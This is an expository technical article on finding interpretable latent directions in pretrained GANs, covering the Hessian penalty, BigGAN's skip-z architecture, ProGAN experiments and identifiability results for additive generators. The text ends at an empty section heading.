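# Finding interpretable directions in pretrained GANs: the Hessian penalty on BigGAN and its alternatives

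## Latent directions, BigGAN and the mathematics needed

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Changing the numbers usually changes the picture in several ways at once. But moving the input along certain straight lines produces a change that a person can name, such as zooming in, rotating the object or removing the background. In 2020 and 2021, several research groups looked for such lines in GANs that were already trained, without retraining them or using labelled pictures.

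The methods differ mainly in which directions they look for. *The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) looks for directions whose effects do not depend on one another. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020) looks for directions whose effects a second network can tell apart. *GANSpace* (Härkönen et al.) looks for the directions along which an early layer of the network varies most, and other methods start from the network's first derivatives. All of them use the same few mathematical objects.

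### The generator and its latent vector

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the idea of training two networks against each other. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data. Training looks for

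min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over real images and the second over random z. D raises the sum by giving real images values near 1 and generated images values near 0. G lowers it by producing images that D rates as real. If both networks could be any function whatever, this game would have a unique solution, in which G reproduces the distribution of the training data and D outputs ½ everywhere. Real training only approximates that. Once it is over, the generator alone is enough to make pictures.

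The vector z is the latent vector, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. The entries of z are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). With 120 entries, z has a length of about √120, or 11. Its component along any line through the origin also follows the standard normal distribution, so about 95% of samples lie within 2 of zero along that line. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) puts the chance of a sample lying more than 5 from zero along a given line at under one in a million for a 512-number vector. Because the distribution is the same in every direction, it can't be used to find the useful ones, as Härkönen and colleagues point out, so that information has to come from the generator.

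Image generation has since moved largely to diffusion and flow models, which typically generate an image in many small steps instead of a single pass. Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* that methods for interpreting GAN latent spaces do not carry over straightforwardly to these models.

### BigGAN

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained BigGAN on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, at image widths of 128, 256 and 512 pixels. At 128 pixels they cut the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of the gap between generated and real images, from the previous best of 18.65 to 7.4. Training took 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialised hardware, which few other groups could match, but they released the trained weights, so many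 people could study the finished generator.

BigGAN is class-conditional, meaning that its generator takes a category such as "golden retriever" as well as z. A learned table maps the category to a class embedding of 128 numbers, which every stage of the network shares. Each stage converts the embedding into gains and biases, which multiply and shift its internal features during a normalisation step. Studies of latent directions usually hold the category fixed, so the notation G(z) omits it.

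In a plain GAN, the latent vector z enters only at the first layer. Each later layer i computes its features from those of the previous layer, yᵢ = Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁). BigGAN also feeds z to later layers, yᵢ = Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁, z), which Brock and colleagues call skip-z. They wanted z to influence features directly at several resolutions, from coarse layout to fine texture. The gains were modest, about 4% in performance and a further 18% in training speed.

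The original BigGAN does this by cutting z into chunks of 20 numbers. The 128-pixel generator begins with a linear layer that produces a 4×4 grid of features, followed by five residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) that each double the width of the grid. Each of these six stages takes one chunk, so z has 120 numbers. Each block joins its chunk to the class embedding and computes its gains and biases from the resulting 148 numbers. Generators for larger images have more blocks and therefore a longer z.

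BigGAN-deep, a variant with four times as many layers, concatenates the whole of z with the class embedding and passes all 256 numbers to every block, instead of splitting z into chunks.

| Model | Image width (pixels) | Length of z | Latent numbers each block receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 128 | 120 | its own 20 |
| BigGAN | 256 | 140 | its own 20 |
| BigGAN | 512 | 160 | its own 20 |
| BigGAN-deep | 128, 256 or 512 | 128 | all 128 |

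Because of this wiring, the coordinate axes (the directions that change one entry of z and leave the rest alone) have different effects in the two models. In the 128-pixel BigGAN, changing the third entry alters the first grid of features, on which everything later depends, while changing entry 115 affects only the gains and biases of the last block. Peebles and colleagues found that some of the entries that go straight to deeper layers already control things like lighting and background removal by themselves. In BigGAN-deep, every entry reaches every block, so no axis is tied to a particular one. Voynov and Babenko used the 128-pixel BigGAN, where z has 120 entries, and Härkönen and colleagues used the 512-pixel BigGAN-deep, where it has 128. A finding about coordinate axes in one of these models therefore may not hold in the other.

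### Directions, interpretable and disentangled

A direction is a unit vector n in latent space. An edit compares G(z) with G(z + αn), keeping the network and category the same. If z = (0.5, −1), n = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2, the edited input is (1.7, 0.6). Because n has length 1, α is the distance the input moves. Samples seldom lie further than 2 from zero along any direction, so a step of 1 stays within the usual range, while a step of 6 moves z to a region that random sampling practically never reaches, where the image may stop changing or stop looking real.

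A direction is interpretable if a person can name its effect and the effect is the same on different images. To test this, Voynov and Babenko showed human assessors the same direction applied to ten random latent vectors. They asked whether the direction operates consistently across them and whether it affects a single factor of variation that is easy to interpret. A direction counted as interpretable only if the assessor answered yes to both questions.

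A set of directions is disentangled if each direction changes one factor of variation and leaves the others alone. Peebles and colleagues adjusted a GAN trained on synthetic scenes, each containing two simple objects, and one latent entry came to control the colour of both objects together. That direction is interpretable because its effect is easy to name. But the two colours vary independently in the training scenes, so they are two factors, and a set containing this direction cannot be disentangled.

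That conclusion was possible because the people who made the scenes knew all ten factors that went into them. No such list exists for photographs, so whether "rotation" of a dog is one factor or several that happen to vary together is partly a matter of judgement.

### Derivatives, orthonormal matrices and eigenvectors

The remaining tools fit on a toy generator with two latent numbers and two pixels:

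x₁ = 4z₁ + z₁z₂
x₂ = 3z₂

**Jacobian.** The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives, with one row per pixel and one column per latent entry. Here its rows are (4 + z₂, z₁) and (0, 3). At z = (1, 2) they become (6, 1) and (0, 3), so raising z₁ by 0.1 raises the first pixel by 0.6 and does not change the second. For a small step α along any direction n, the image changes by approximately αJn. The Jacobian depends on z. At the origin its rows are (4, 0) and (0, 3), so raising z₁ by 0.1 raises the first pixel by only 0.4.

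**Output Hessian.** Second derivatives measure that dependence. Each output has its own output Hessian H, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to every pair of latent entries. For the first pixel, the rows of H are (0, 1) and (1, 0); for the second pixel, H is all zeros. The off-diagonal 1 means that z₁ and z₂ interact in the first pixel. Raising z₁ from 0 to 1 adds 4 to that pixel when z₂ = 0, 5 when z₂ = 1 and 6 when z₂ = 2. If the off-diagonal entry were zero everywhere, the effect of z₁ on that pixel would not depend on z₂.

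**Orthonormal matrix.** A direction matrix A holds several directions as its columns. It is orthonormal if every column has length 1 and every two columns are perpendicular, which in symbols is AᵀA = I, the identity matrix. A square orthonormal matrix rotates or reflects the latent space without stretching it, and a rotated standard normal vector is still a standard normal vector. Take the columns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and let w₁ and w₂ measure the distance moved along each. Then z₁z₂ = (w₁² − w₂²)/2, and the first pixel becomes

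x₁ = 2√2(w₁ + w₂) + (w₁² − w₂²)/2

with no product of w₁ and w₂ left in it. The two new directions do not interact, although the two old ones did.

**Eigenvector.** An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. The first pixel's Hessian maps (1, 1) to itself and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), so these vectors are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The columns of A above are therefore eigenvectors of H. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and turning the axes to line up with them makes the matrix diagonal.

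Eigenvectors also give the direction in which a small step changes the image most. The squared size of the change is about α² times nᵀJᵀJn, which is largest when n is the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue. (Up to a constant factor, JᵀJ is also the distance Hessian, which is different from the output Hessian.) At the origin of the toy generator, JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 16 and 9, so its eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, and the first axis has the largest effect.

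The two criteria disagree even here, though neither answer is wrong. The coordinate axes are the natural choice if we judge by the size of the effect at the origin, and their effects fall on separate pixels. The diagonals are better if we judge by interaction, although a step along either one changes both pixels.

The matrices are larger in a real generator such as BigGAN. A 128×128 colour image has 49,152 output values, so J has 49,152 rows and 120 columns, and there are 49,152 output Hessians, each 120×120. One rotation could remove all the interactions in the toy example because only one of its pixels had any. In general, no single rotation makes all the Hessians diagonal, so a method that aims for this can only make the interactions small.

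### Directions from labels and from programmed edits

Before the unsupervised methods, researchers found directions by specifying the change they wanted. Shen and colleagues did this for GANs that generate faces. They trained a classifier on labelled celebrity photographs to score smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, and worked out head pose from predicted facial landmarks. Then they generated 500,000 faces from random latent vectors and scored each one. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring vectors and used 70% of these to fit a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The direction n is perpendicular to this boundary. Moving z along n changes that attribute, for example by making the face older or adding glasses.

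The boundaries correctly classified more than 95% of the extreme faces held back from fitting. On the full range of random faces, accuracy was between 75% (age) and 90% (pose). This is good evidence that such attributes line up roughly with straight lines in latent space.

The age and gender directions had a cosine of 0.49, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, and faces made older tended to turn male. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the training photographs, where the older people are more often men. They subtracted from the age direction its projection on the gender direction, which is 0.49 times the gender direction, leaving a vector perpendicular to gender. This works if one knows which attribute is interfering and has a direction for it.

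Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, did without labels and worked on BigGAN itself. They picked changes that a few lines of code can make to any picture: zooming, shifting, rotating, recolouring. For each one they searched for the vector w that minimises the average of

‖G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)‖²

where edit(G(z), α) is the generated picture after the program has altered it by an amount α. The search used 20,000 latent vectors and produced one w for all 1,000 categories. A shifted picture has a blank strip along one side, so they left the strip out of the comparison and the generator had to fill it. When a daisy moved down, sky appeared above it.

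They also trained a small neural network to learn a curved path instead of a straight one. The straight path fell short of the requested zoom more often but kept the pictures more realistic, and they judged the two equally effective overall. This result is a major reason for studying straight lines.

Both approaches can find only the kinds of directions that the researcher thought to look for, because the researcher has to choose which attributes to label or which edits to program. Voynov and Babenko made this their main argument for an unsupervised search, and background removal is their best example. They found a direction in BigGAN that turns the background white and leaves the object unchanged. Programming that edit would require a tool that already separates objects from their backgrounds, and they later used the direction to train such a tool. An unsupervised search doesn't label the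 directions it finds, so somebody has to look at the images and decide what, if anything, each one does.

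## Independent effects: the Hessian penalty defined and tested

In the toy generator x₁ = 4z₁ + z₁z₂, the effect of z₁ on the pixel x₁ depends on z₂, and the off-diagonal entry of the pixel's Hessian measures how strongly. Peebles and colleagues define a generator as disentangled when the effect of changing one entry of z on the output does not depend on the other entries. They used this definition mainly to train generators, but also to look for directions in a frozen BigGAN.

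### From zero mixed derivatives to sums

For a single output G(z), such as one pixel, the Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ is the derivative of ∂G/∂zᵢ with respect to zⱼ. The Hessian penalty adds up the squares of all the off-diagonal entries:

L_H = Σ Hᵢⱼ², summed over all i ≠ j

The sum excludes the diagonal entries because Hᵢᵢ describes how the effect of zᵢ changes with zᵢ itself, which the definition does not restrict.

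If the penalty is zero at every z, the generator must be a sum of functions that each depend on one latent entry. With two entries, ∂G/∂z₁ can depend only on z₁. Integrating it over z₁ gives a function A(z₁) plus a remainder that does not involve z₁, so G(z) = A(z₁) + B(z₂). Conversely, every sum of this form has a zero mixed derivative. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan et al., 2023) proves the equivalence for any number of entries. It also proves that, when entries are grouped, the Hessian is zero outside the groups' own blocks exactly when the output is a sum of functions, one per group. The paper calls such a generator additive. With twelve latent entries and no grouping, an additive generator produces twelve pictures, each depending on one entry, and adds them pixel by pixel.

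### What the criterion accepts and rejects

The function z₁ + z₂² passes because its mixed derivative is zero, even though it is curved in z₂. The product z₁z₂ fails because its mixed derivative is 1 everywhere.

Brightness and shape are a harder case. Suppose z₁ sets the brightness and z₂ the shape, so that a pixel has the value x = exp(z₁) · s(z₂). A 10% increase in brightness adds 0.08 to a pixel with value 0.8 but only 0.01 to a pixel with value 0.1. Since the shape determines which pixels are bright, the effect of z₁ on a given pixel depends on z₂. The mixed derivative, exp(z₁) · s′(z₂), is generally nonzero, so the pair fails the test. Most people would still call the two factors independent, since one can dim or brighten an object of any shape.

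If we measure the logarithm of the pixel instead, we get log x = z₁ + log s(z₂), and the same pair passes. Lachapelle and colleagues note more generally that if an output is a known invertible function of a sum, undoing that function makes it additive. Whether a pair passes therefore depends on both the generator and the quantity we measure. This matters in practice because we can apply the penalty to any layer. An early layer may represent brightness and shape in separate features that do not interact, while later layers multiply them, so a low penalty on features does not guarantee a low penalty on pixels.

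The criterion also accepts some undesirable generators. A generator that ignores z has a Hessian of zeros. The function βz₁³ passes for any β, however abruptly the output changes. A linear output such as 4z₁ + 3z₂ passes along every choice of axes, because rotating the latent space leaves it linear. Where a generator is close to linear, the penalty therefore gives almost no basis for preferring some directions over others.

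### Estimating the penalty

Training against all the output Hessians of an image exactly would require third derivatives. Peebles and colleagues avoid this with an estimator that they trace to work by Hutchinson in 1989. Draw a random vector v whose entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consider the number vᵀHv, the second derivative of the output along v (times the squared length of v). Written out, it is

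vᵀHv = Σ Hᵢᵢvᵢ² + Σ Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ, with i ≠ j in the second sum

Every vᵢ² equals 1, so the first sum is the same for every draw. Only the off-diagonal entries make the result vary. Because H is symmetric, each pair i, j appears twice, and the varying part is 2Σ Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over pairs with i < j. The products vᵢvⱼ have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, so the variance is 4Σ Hᵢⱼ² over those pairs. Counting each pair in both orders turns this into the theorem:

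Var(vᵀHv) = 2 Σ Hᵢⱼ², summed over all i ≠ j

For example, let H have the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). The vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, and the vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give 1 + 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. The mean is 3 and the variance is 1, which matches the theorem's 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. The penalty is half the variance, 0.5. The training code omits the division by 2 because it only rescales the penalty's weight.

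No Hessian needs to exist explicitly, because three evaluations of the generator approximate vᵀHv:

vᵀHv ≈ [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε²

Peebles and colleagues use ε = 0.1. For G = z₁z₂ at z = (1, 2), the finite difference is (2.31 − 4 + 1.71) / 0.01 = 2 for v = (1, 1) and −2 for v = (1, −1). The variance of these two values is 4, which matches 2 × (1 + 1), twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal Hessian entries. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, but comparing points a small distance apart still detects changes in slope between the pieces.

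In practice they draw only two vectors v for each z, which takes five evaluations of the generator, and compute the sample variance for each output. A single estimate is noisy. In the 2×2 example, both draws give the same value half the time, so the estimate is 0. Otherwise it is (4 − 2)²/2 = 2, so the estimates average to the correct value of 1.

The penalty is computed for each output, so the values must be combined into one number per image. Peebles and colleagues take the maximum over outputs when training generators and the mean when searching for directions in BigGAN. They found that the maximum regularises more strongly in some cases, but they did not study the choice thoroughly. The mean keeps the estimate correct on average, while the maximum tends to be too high because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to exceed the largest true value.

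### Training ProGAN with the penalty

ProGAN is an earlier GAN trained on progressively larger images. Peebles and colleagues gave it 12 latent entries and no category input, and had it generate 128-pixel images. They added the penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the generator's usual loss and left the discriminator's loss unchanged. They applied the penalty to the first ten of the thirteen convolutions, not to the pixels. They tried both training from scratch and fine-tuning a finished generator. Both change the generator's weights, aiming to make the coordinate axes meaningful, whereas a search in a frozen generator can only look for directions that are already meaningful.

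Edges+Shoes mixes 50,000 shoe photographs with 50,000 edge drawings. In the ordinary ProGAN, no single entry of z switched cleanly between the two. After fine-tuning, z₆ did. The generator drew edges when z₆ was below zero and produced shoes when it was above. Raising z₆ further changed the shoe's style and colour but kept its structure. Another entry changed the shoe's height without switching between drawings and photographs. InfoGAN, an older method that trains an extra network to recover part of z from the picture, did not find separate factors on this dataset.

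CLEVR images are computer renderings of simple solids, so the true factors of variation are known. Peebles and colleagues made three versions of about 10,000 images each. CLEVR-Simple shows one object with four factors (colour, shape, horizontal position and vertical position). CLEVR-1FOV shows a red cube that moves along one line. CLEVR-Complex has two objects and ten factors. In a fourth experiment, CLEVR-U, they trained a GAN on CLEVR-Simple with only three latent entries, fewer than the dataset's four factors.

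On CLEVR-Simple, the method placed all four factors on separate entries, with colour spread over two. After fine-tuning on CLEVR-Complex, one entry mainly controlled the vertical position of the leftmost object, though the object's colour sometimes still shifted a little. Before fine-tuning, the same entry had also greatly altered the other object.

The penalty made many of the twelve entries nearly inactive. Peebles and colleagues define the activeness of an entry as the variance of each pixel when that entry varies and the others are held fixed, averaged over pixels. In the ordinary ProGAN, activeness was fairly even across entries, regardless of how many factors the data had. With the penalty, six entries became nearly inactive on CLEVR-Simple, and all but one did on CLEVR-1FOV. This is expected, since an entry with no effect contributes only zeros to the Hessian. It is useful when the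 number of factors in a dataset is unknown, but the penalty would also reward dropping a real factor, and only the adversarial loss counteracts that.

### Smoothness, image quality and the diagonal

Peebles and colleagues report two standard measures. Perceptual path length (PPL) takes two random latent vectors, moves a small fraction α of the way from one to the other along an arc, and measures how much the image changes:

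PPL = average of d(G(z), G(z′)) / α²

Here z′ is the point reached and d is a distance between images based on the features of a neural network. Lower values mean greater smoothness. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of such features in generated and real images, and lower is better. The table compares a generator fine-tuned with the penalty with an ordinary ProGAN trained for the same total number of iterations. The last two columns give the share of output Hessians whose largest entry lies on the diagonal.

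| Dataset | PPL, ordinary | PPL, penalty | FID, ordinary | FID, penalty | Diagonal, ordinary | Diagonal, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges+Shoes | 3154.1 | 554.1 | 10.8 | 17.3 | 64.9% | 81.0% |
| CLEVR-Simple | 64.5 | 39.7 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 69.3% | 85.7% |
| CLEVR-Complex | 84.4 | 74.7 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 63.8% | 85.4% |
| CLEVR-U | 697.7 | 61.6 | 3.4 | 26.8 | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| CLEVR-1FOV | 30.3 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 78.7% | 87.9% |

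The images changed more smoothly on all five datasets, but their quality improved only on the dataset with a single factor and fell on the other four. Training from scratch with the penalty usually reduced quality even more, raising the FID to 25.0 on CLEVR-Simple and 21.1 on CLEVR-Complex.

PPL is weak evidence of disentanglement, though. A generator that ignored z would have a PPL of zero, so the elevenfold drop on CLEVR-U, where FID rose from 3.4 to 26.8, may partly reflect lost variety. PPL also doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the latent space leaves both the normal distribution and the arcs between samples unchanged, so a generator with colour on one axis and position on another has the same PPL as a rotated version in which every axis mixes the two. Peebles and colleagues give the example of βz³, which has zero penalty but can have an arbitrarily large PPL, and they found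 that a smaller penalty did not in general go with a lower PPL.

The diagonal shares directly test whether the training made the Hessians more diagonal. They come from 100 generated images per model, with one Hessian for each of the 49,152 pixel values. If every distinct entry of a 12×12 symmetric matrix were equally likely to be the largest, the largest would be on the diagonal 12 times in 78, or 15% of the time. The ordinary ProGANs with 12 entries already had shares of 64% to 79%, so a plain generator is far from fully entangled by this measure. The penalty raised the share by about 9 to 22 points, measured on pixels, even though it was applied during training only to features at least three convolutions earlier.

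The second statistic, the average size of diagonal entries relative to off-diagonal ones, rose from 1.6 to 4.5 on Edges+Shoes with fine-tuning but stayed at 2.2 on CLEVR-U. The largest value, 61.3, came from training on CLEVR-1FOV from scratch. Part of that figure reflects inactive latent entries, because a generator with one active latent entry has only one non-negligible Hessian entry, which lies on the diagonal.

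### Failures and remedies

Peebles and colleagues call their method a weak prior and describe several ways it fails. The entry mentioned earlier that controlled two objects' colours at once came from CLEVR-Complex. The penalty cannot prevent this. Suppose a pixel on one object has the value x₁ = w₁ + w₂ and a pixel on the other has the value x₂ = w₁ − w₂. Each pixel is a sum of one-variable functions, so the penalty is zero, although w₁ changes both objects.

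Fine-tuning could also make the generator collapse. The remedy was to raise λ gradually from zero over 100,000 or a million training steps. Even then, image quality usually dropped suddenly at the start and then recovered. λ was cut from 0.1 to 0.025 for CLEVR-1FOV and CLEVR-U, the two datasets where quality suffered most.

A third failure comes from the scale of the features. If one layer shrinks its output tenfold and the next multiplies it by ten, the picture stays the same but the penalty on the first layer falls a hundredfold. Peebles and colleagues saw filters shrink this way without improving disentanglement, so they measured the penalty immediately after normalisation layers, which fix the scale. They also included deeper layers, because a penalty on early layers alone could fall sharply with no visible effect.

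*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) points out that scaling up the latent entries has the same effect as scaling down the features. This isn't a problem for a GAN, because its latent distribution is fixed. But an autoencoder trains an encoder, which turns images into latent vectors, along with a decoder, which turns them back into images, so the scale of the latent entries can change during training. *Tripod* therefore multiplies each second derivative by the standard deviations of its two latent entries and divides the off-diagonal sum of squares by the sum of squares over all entries. For the 2×2 matrix above, with standard deviations of 1, this gives 0.5 / 5.5, or 0.09, and multiplying the matrix by any constant doesn't change the ratio. The estimate needs one extra set of normally distributed random vectors and makes each training step about 2.5 times slower.

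They tested it in an autoencoder on four image datasets with known factors, three of rendered images and one of photographs of a real robot. Their full model, which combines three techniques, scored 0.78 for modularity (the degree to which each latent entry carries information about only one factor). Without the normalised penalty it scored 0.70. A version using the original penalty and older forms of the other two techniques scored 0.68. That version tended to keep unneeded entries active, the opposite of what happened in ProGAN, because shrinking an entry forces the decoder to amplify it, which raises the curvature and therefore the penalty.

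The normalised penalty produces a real gain, but it may not be necessary for that gain. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks from an ordinary autoencoder followed by independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the latent vectors. Independent component analysis cannot do the same for a GAN with normally distributed inputs, because the input's coordinates are independent along every set of perpendicular axes.

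### When additivity identifies the true factors

Peebles and colleagues offered experiments and an intuition but no proof that a diagonal Hessian recovers the factors that produced the data. Three years later, Lachapelle and colleagues supplied a proof for autoencoders. They assume that the true image-generating process and the learned decoder are both additive, smooth and one-to-one, and that the decoder reproduces every training image exactly. Under two further conditions, each learned block of latent entries then corresponds to exactly one true block, up to reordering and any smooth invertible transformation within the block. Entries inside a block may stay mixed. For example, if a block holds a ball's position, the learned entries may describe that position along different axes. The factors need not be statistically independent.

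The first condition is sufficient nonlinearity, and rotating two axes shows why it is needed. Let the image be f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), and let w₁ and w₂ be the coordinates along axes turned by 45 degrees. The mixed derivative with respect to w₁ and w₂ is

½ (f₁″(z₁) − f₂″(z₂))

If the two factors have different second-order effects on the image, this is not zero, and the penalty detects the rotation. If both effects are linear, or both are the same quadratic, as in z₁² + z₂², it is zero everywhere and the penalty can't distinguish the rotated axes from the original ones. The theorem allows any smooth remixing of the factors, not just rotations, so it requires a stronger condition. The first and second derivatives of all the block functions, taken as images, must be linearly independent at every point.

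The second condition is that the latent values in the training data form a connected region and that each block's function is one-to-one. Otherwise, a learned entry could follow one factor in one part of the data and a different factor elsewhere.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the result on 64-pixel images of two moving balls. They built the decoder as a sum of two networks, one per ball, instead of using a penalty, and compared it with an ordinary decoder. They scored how well the learned blocks predicted the true ones, with 100 being perfect. When the balls moved only vertically, the additive decoder scored 91.5 and the ordinary one 70.6. When the balls moved in both directions and their positions were dependent, the scores were 99.9 and 78.1. In the vertical version, the training images never showed both balls in the upper half, but the additive decoder could still generate such images.

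Their theorem explains only part of the CLEVR successes, though they describe it as "a rigorous explanation" of them. In CLEVR-Simple, a pixel shows the object's colour if the object covers it and the background otherwise, so the effect of colour on a pixel depends on position and shape. The true process is therefore not additive in the four factors, and the theorem would put all four in one block. It can account for separating one object from another, but not for separating an object's colour from its position, which the fine-tuned ProGAN did. CLEVR-Complex has two objects and so is closer to the theorem's setting, but there both objects' colours ended up on one entry. The theorem also assumes a mixed derivative of exactly zero, which none of the trained generators had.

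*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the additivity assumption and ranks interactions by order. Two groups of entries have no interaction if they never affect the same pixel, and at most first-order interaction if their mixed second derivatives are zero, which is the additive case. At most second-order interaction also allows products of entries from different groups, each multiplied by a fixed image. Brady and colleagues prove that a model can recover the groups for interactions up to second order, provided that the parts of each group interact in a more complex way than the groups do with one another, and that an independence condition like that of Lachapelle and colleagues holds. They also note that additive generators can represent only trivial interactions, such as those between objects that do not hide each other.

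Penalising high-order derivatives takes too much computation for images, so the experiments use a substitute that discourages each pixel from depending on several groups. On a dataset of simple shapes, the score for separating objects rose from 80.5 to 93.6 with this term and a second one that limits how much information the latent vector carries. The second term alone reached 92.6, so the evidence for limiting interactions is weaker than the theory behind it.

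Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, extend the additive result to generators that are not one-to-one. They note that partial occlusion, shadows and reflections generally break additivity, and that transparent objects satisfy it only if colours mix by exact addition and there is no refraction. These effects are common in ordinary photographs, so the proofs describe an idealised case for a generator like BigGAN.

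An alternative is to require the columns of the Jacobian to be perpendicular. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021) used this condition to train GANs, arguing that it constrains the output as a whole and so handles changes that are correlated across the picture better. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that it makes the true model recoverable up to the usual ambiguities, with or without statistical independence. But Matthes and colleagues write that the condition alone, even when the columns also have length 1, determines the factors only up to a linear map and a shift. For example, suppose a generator copies two normally distributed entries into two pixels. Its Jacobian has perpendicular columns and its output Hessians are zero. Both remain true under any rotation of the entries, and the rotated entries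 are still normally distributed, so neither condition can identify the original axes.

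## The Hessian penalty applied to a frozen BigGAN

Training with the Hessian penalty changes the generator, but Peebles and colleagues also applied the penalty to a BigGAN with frozen weights. They searched for a rotation of its latent space that makes the penalty low, and reported the axes of the rotated space as their directions.

### The algorithm

The unknown is the direction matrix A, which has one row for each entry of z. Peebles and colleagues also give it one column for each entry, so for the 128-pixel BigGAN it would be a 120×120 matrix. They start from a random orthogonal matrix and keep the category fixed. Each step of the search then runs as follows:

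1. Make the columns of A orthonormal.
2. Draw a latent vector z and a one-hot vector w, which has a 1 in one random position and zeros elsewhere. The product Aw is then a single column of A.
3. Draw a step size η uniformly between −5 and 5, and generate the image G(z + ηAw).
4. Estimate the Hessian penalty of each pixel with respect to w, and take the mean over pixels.
5. Change A slightly so that this mean falls.

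The setup comes from Voynov and Babenko, who also add random steps along the columns of a matrix. They train a second network to recognise the steps, whereas Peebles and colleagues use only the Hessian penalty.

The one-hot vector determines only the point at which the penalty is evaluated. The penalty differentiates with respect to every entry of w, including the zeros, so at each point it covers all pairs of columns, not just those that include the chosen one.

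Step 1 uses the Gram-Schmidt procedure. It rescales the first column of A to length 1, subtracts from the second column its projection on the first and rescales the result, subtracts from the third its projections on the first two and rescales again, and so on. Without the unit-length constraint, the search could lower the penalty just by shrinking A. Making the columns a tenth as long would cut the penalty ten-thousandfold without improving any direction.

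Step 5 uses Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the update size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.01. An entry of a random 120-number unit vector typically has a magnitude of about 0.09, and one Adam update can change it by roughly 0.01, so A can turn quite far in a few dozen steps.

Peebles and colleagues also tried the penalty on BigGAN's intermediate features and saw no significant difference. They released PyTorch code for the search in January 2021.

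### What the search optimises

Peebles and colleagues state the objective but do not analyse its effect on A. The derivation below and the worked cases after it are not theirs.

Take one pixel and write F(w) = G(z + ηAw). Call the columns of A a₁, a₂ and so on. Raising the k-th entry of w moves the latent vector by η along aₖ, so the derivative of F with respect to that entry is η times the slope of G along aₖ. Differentiating again with respect to the l-th entry gives η² aₖᵀHaₗ, or for all pairs at once

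Hessian in w = η² AᵀHA

where H is the pixel's output Hessian at the shifted point z + ηAw. The pixel's penalty is therefore

η⁴ Σ (aₖᵀHaₗ)², summed over all k ≠ l

Because A is square and orthogonal, AᵀHA describes the same curvature along different axes, and the squares of its entries have the same total as the squares of the entries of H:

(sum of squared off-diagonal entries) + (sum of squared diagonal entries) = Σ Hᵢⱼ²

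The right-hand side does not contain A, so for a given H, any reduction in the off-diagonal part increases the diagonal part by the same amount. For a single H, the best A consists of its eigenvectors, which make the off-diagonal part zero. But the search needs one A for all 49,152 pixels in every image, with a new image at every step, so it looks for the rotation that comes closest to diagonalising all their Hessians. In signal processing this problem is called approximate joint diagonalisation.

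A rotation also preserves the plain sum of the diagonal entries. If that sum stays the same while the sum of squares grows, the entries must become more unequal. For example, let all four entries of a 2×2 Hessian be 1. Along the coordinate axes, the diagonal entries are 1 and 1. Along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, they are 2 and 0, and the off-diagonal entries are 0. So the search tends to concentrate a pixel's curvature in a few columns and leave the rest flat. Training ProGAN with the penalty also left some latent entries nearly inactive, but that training changed the generator. BigGAN is frozen, so the search can't reduce image quality and can only redistribute curvature that BigGAN already has.

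This argument holds only if A is square. If A had fewer columns than the latent vector has entries, the search could lower the penalty by leaving out the curved directions. Two columns along which the image hardly changes have almost no interaction, and a single column has no pair to penalise. A small set of directions found this way might well be useless.

The total is not quite constant in practice, because H depends on the point z + ηAw, which depends on A. The search can therefore lower the penalty a little by turning columns of A towards regions where the generator's output is flat, for instance where a strong edit has stopped having any effect. Peebles and colleagues don't report whether this happens.

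The factor η⁴ has a larger influence, since a step of 5 counts 625 times as much as a step of 1. If the curvature were the same everywhere, the half of the draws with |η| above 2.5 would supply 97% of the objective, and the fifth with |η| above 4 would supply two-thirds of it. Ordinary latent vectors seldom lie further than 2 from zero along any given direction, so the search relies mostly on images at or beyond the edge of what BigGAN normally produces.

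### Three small generators

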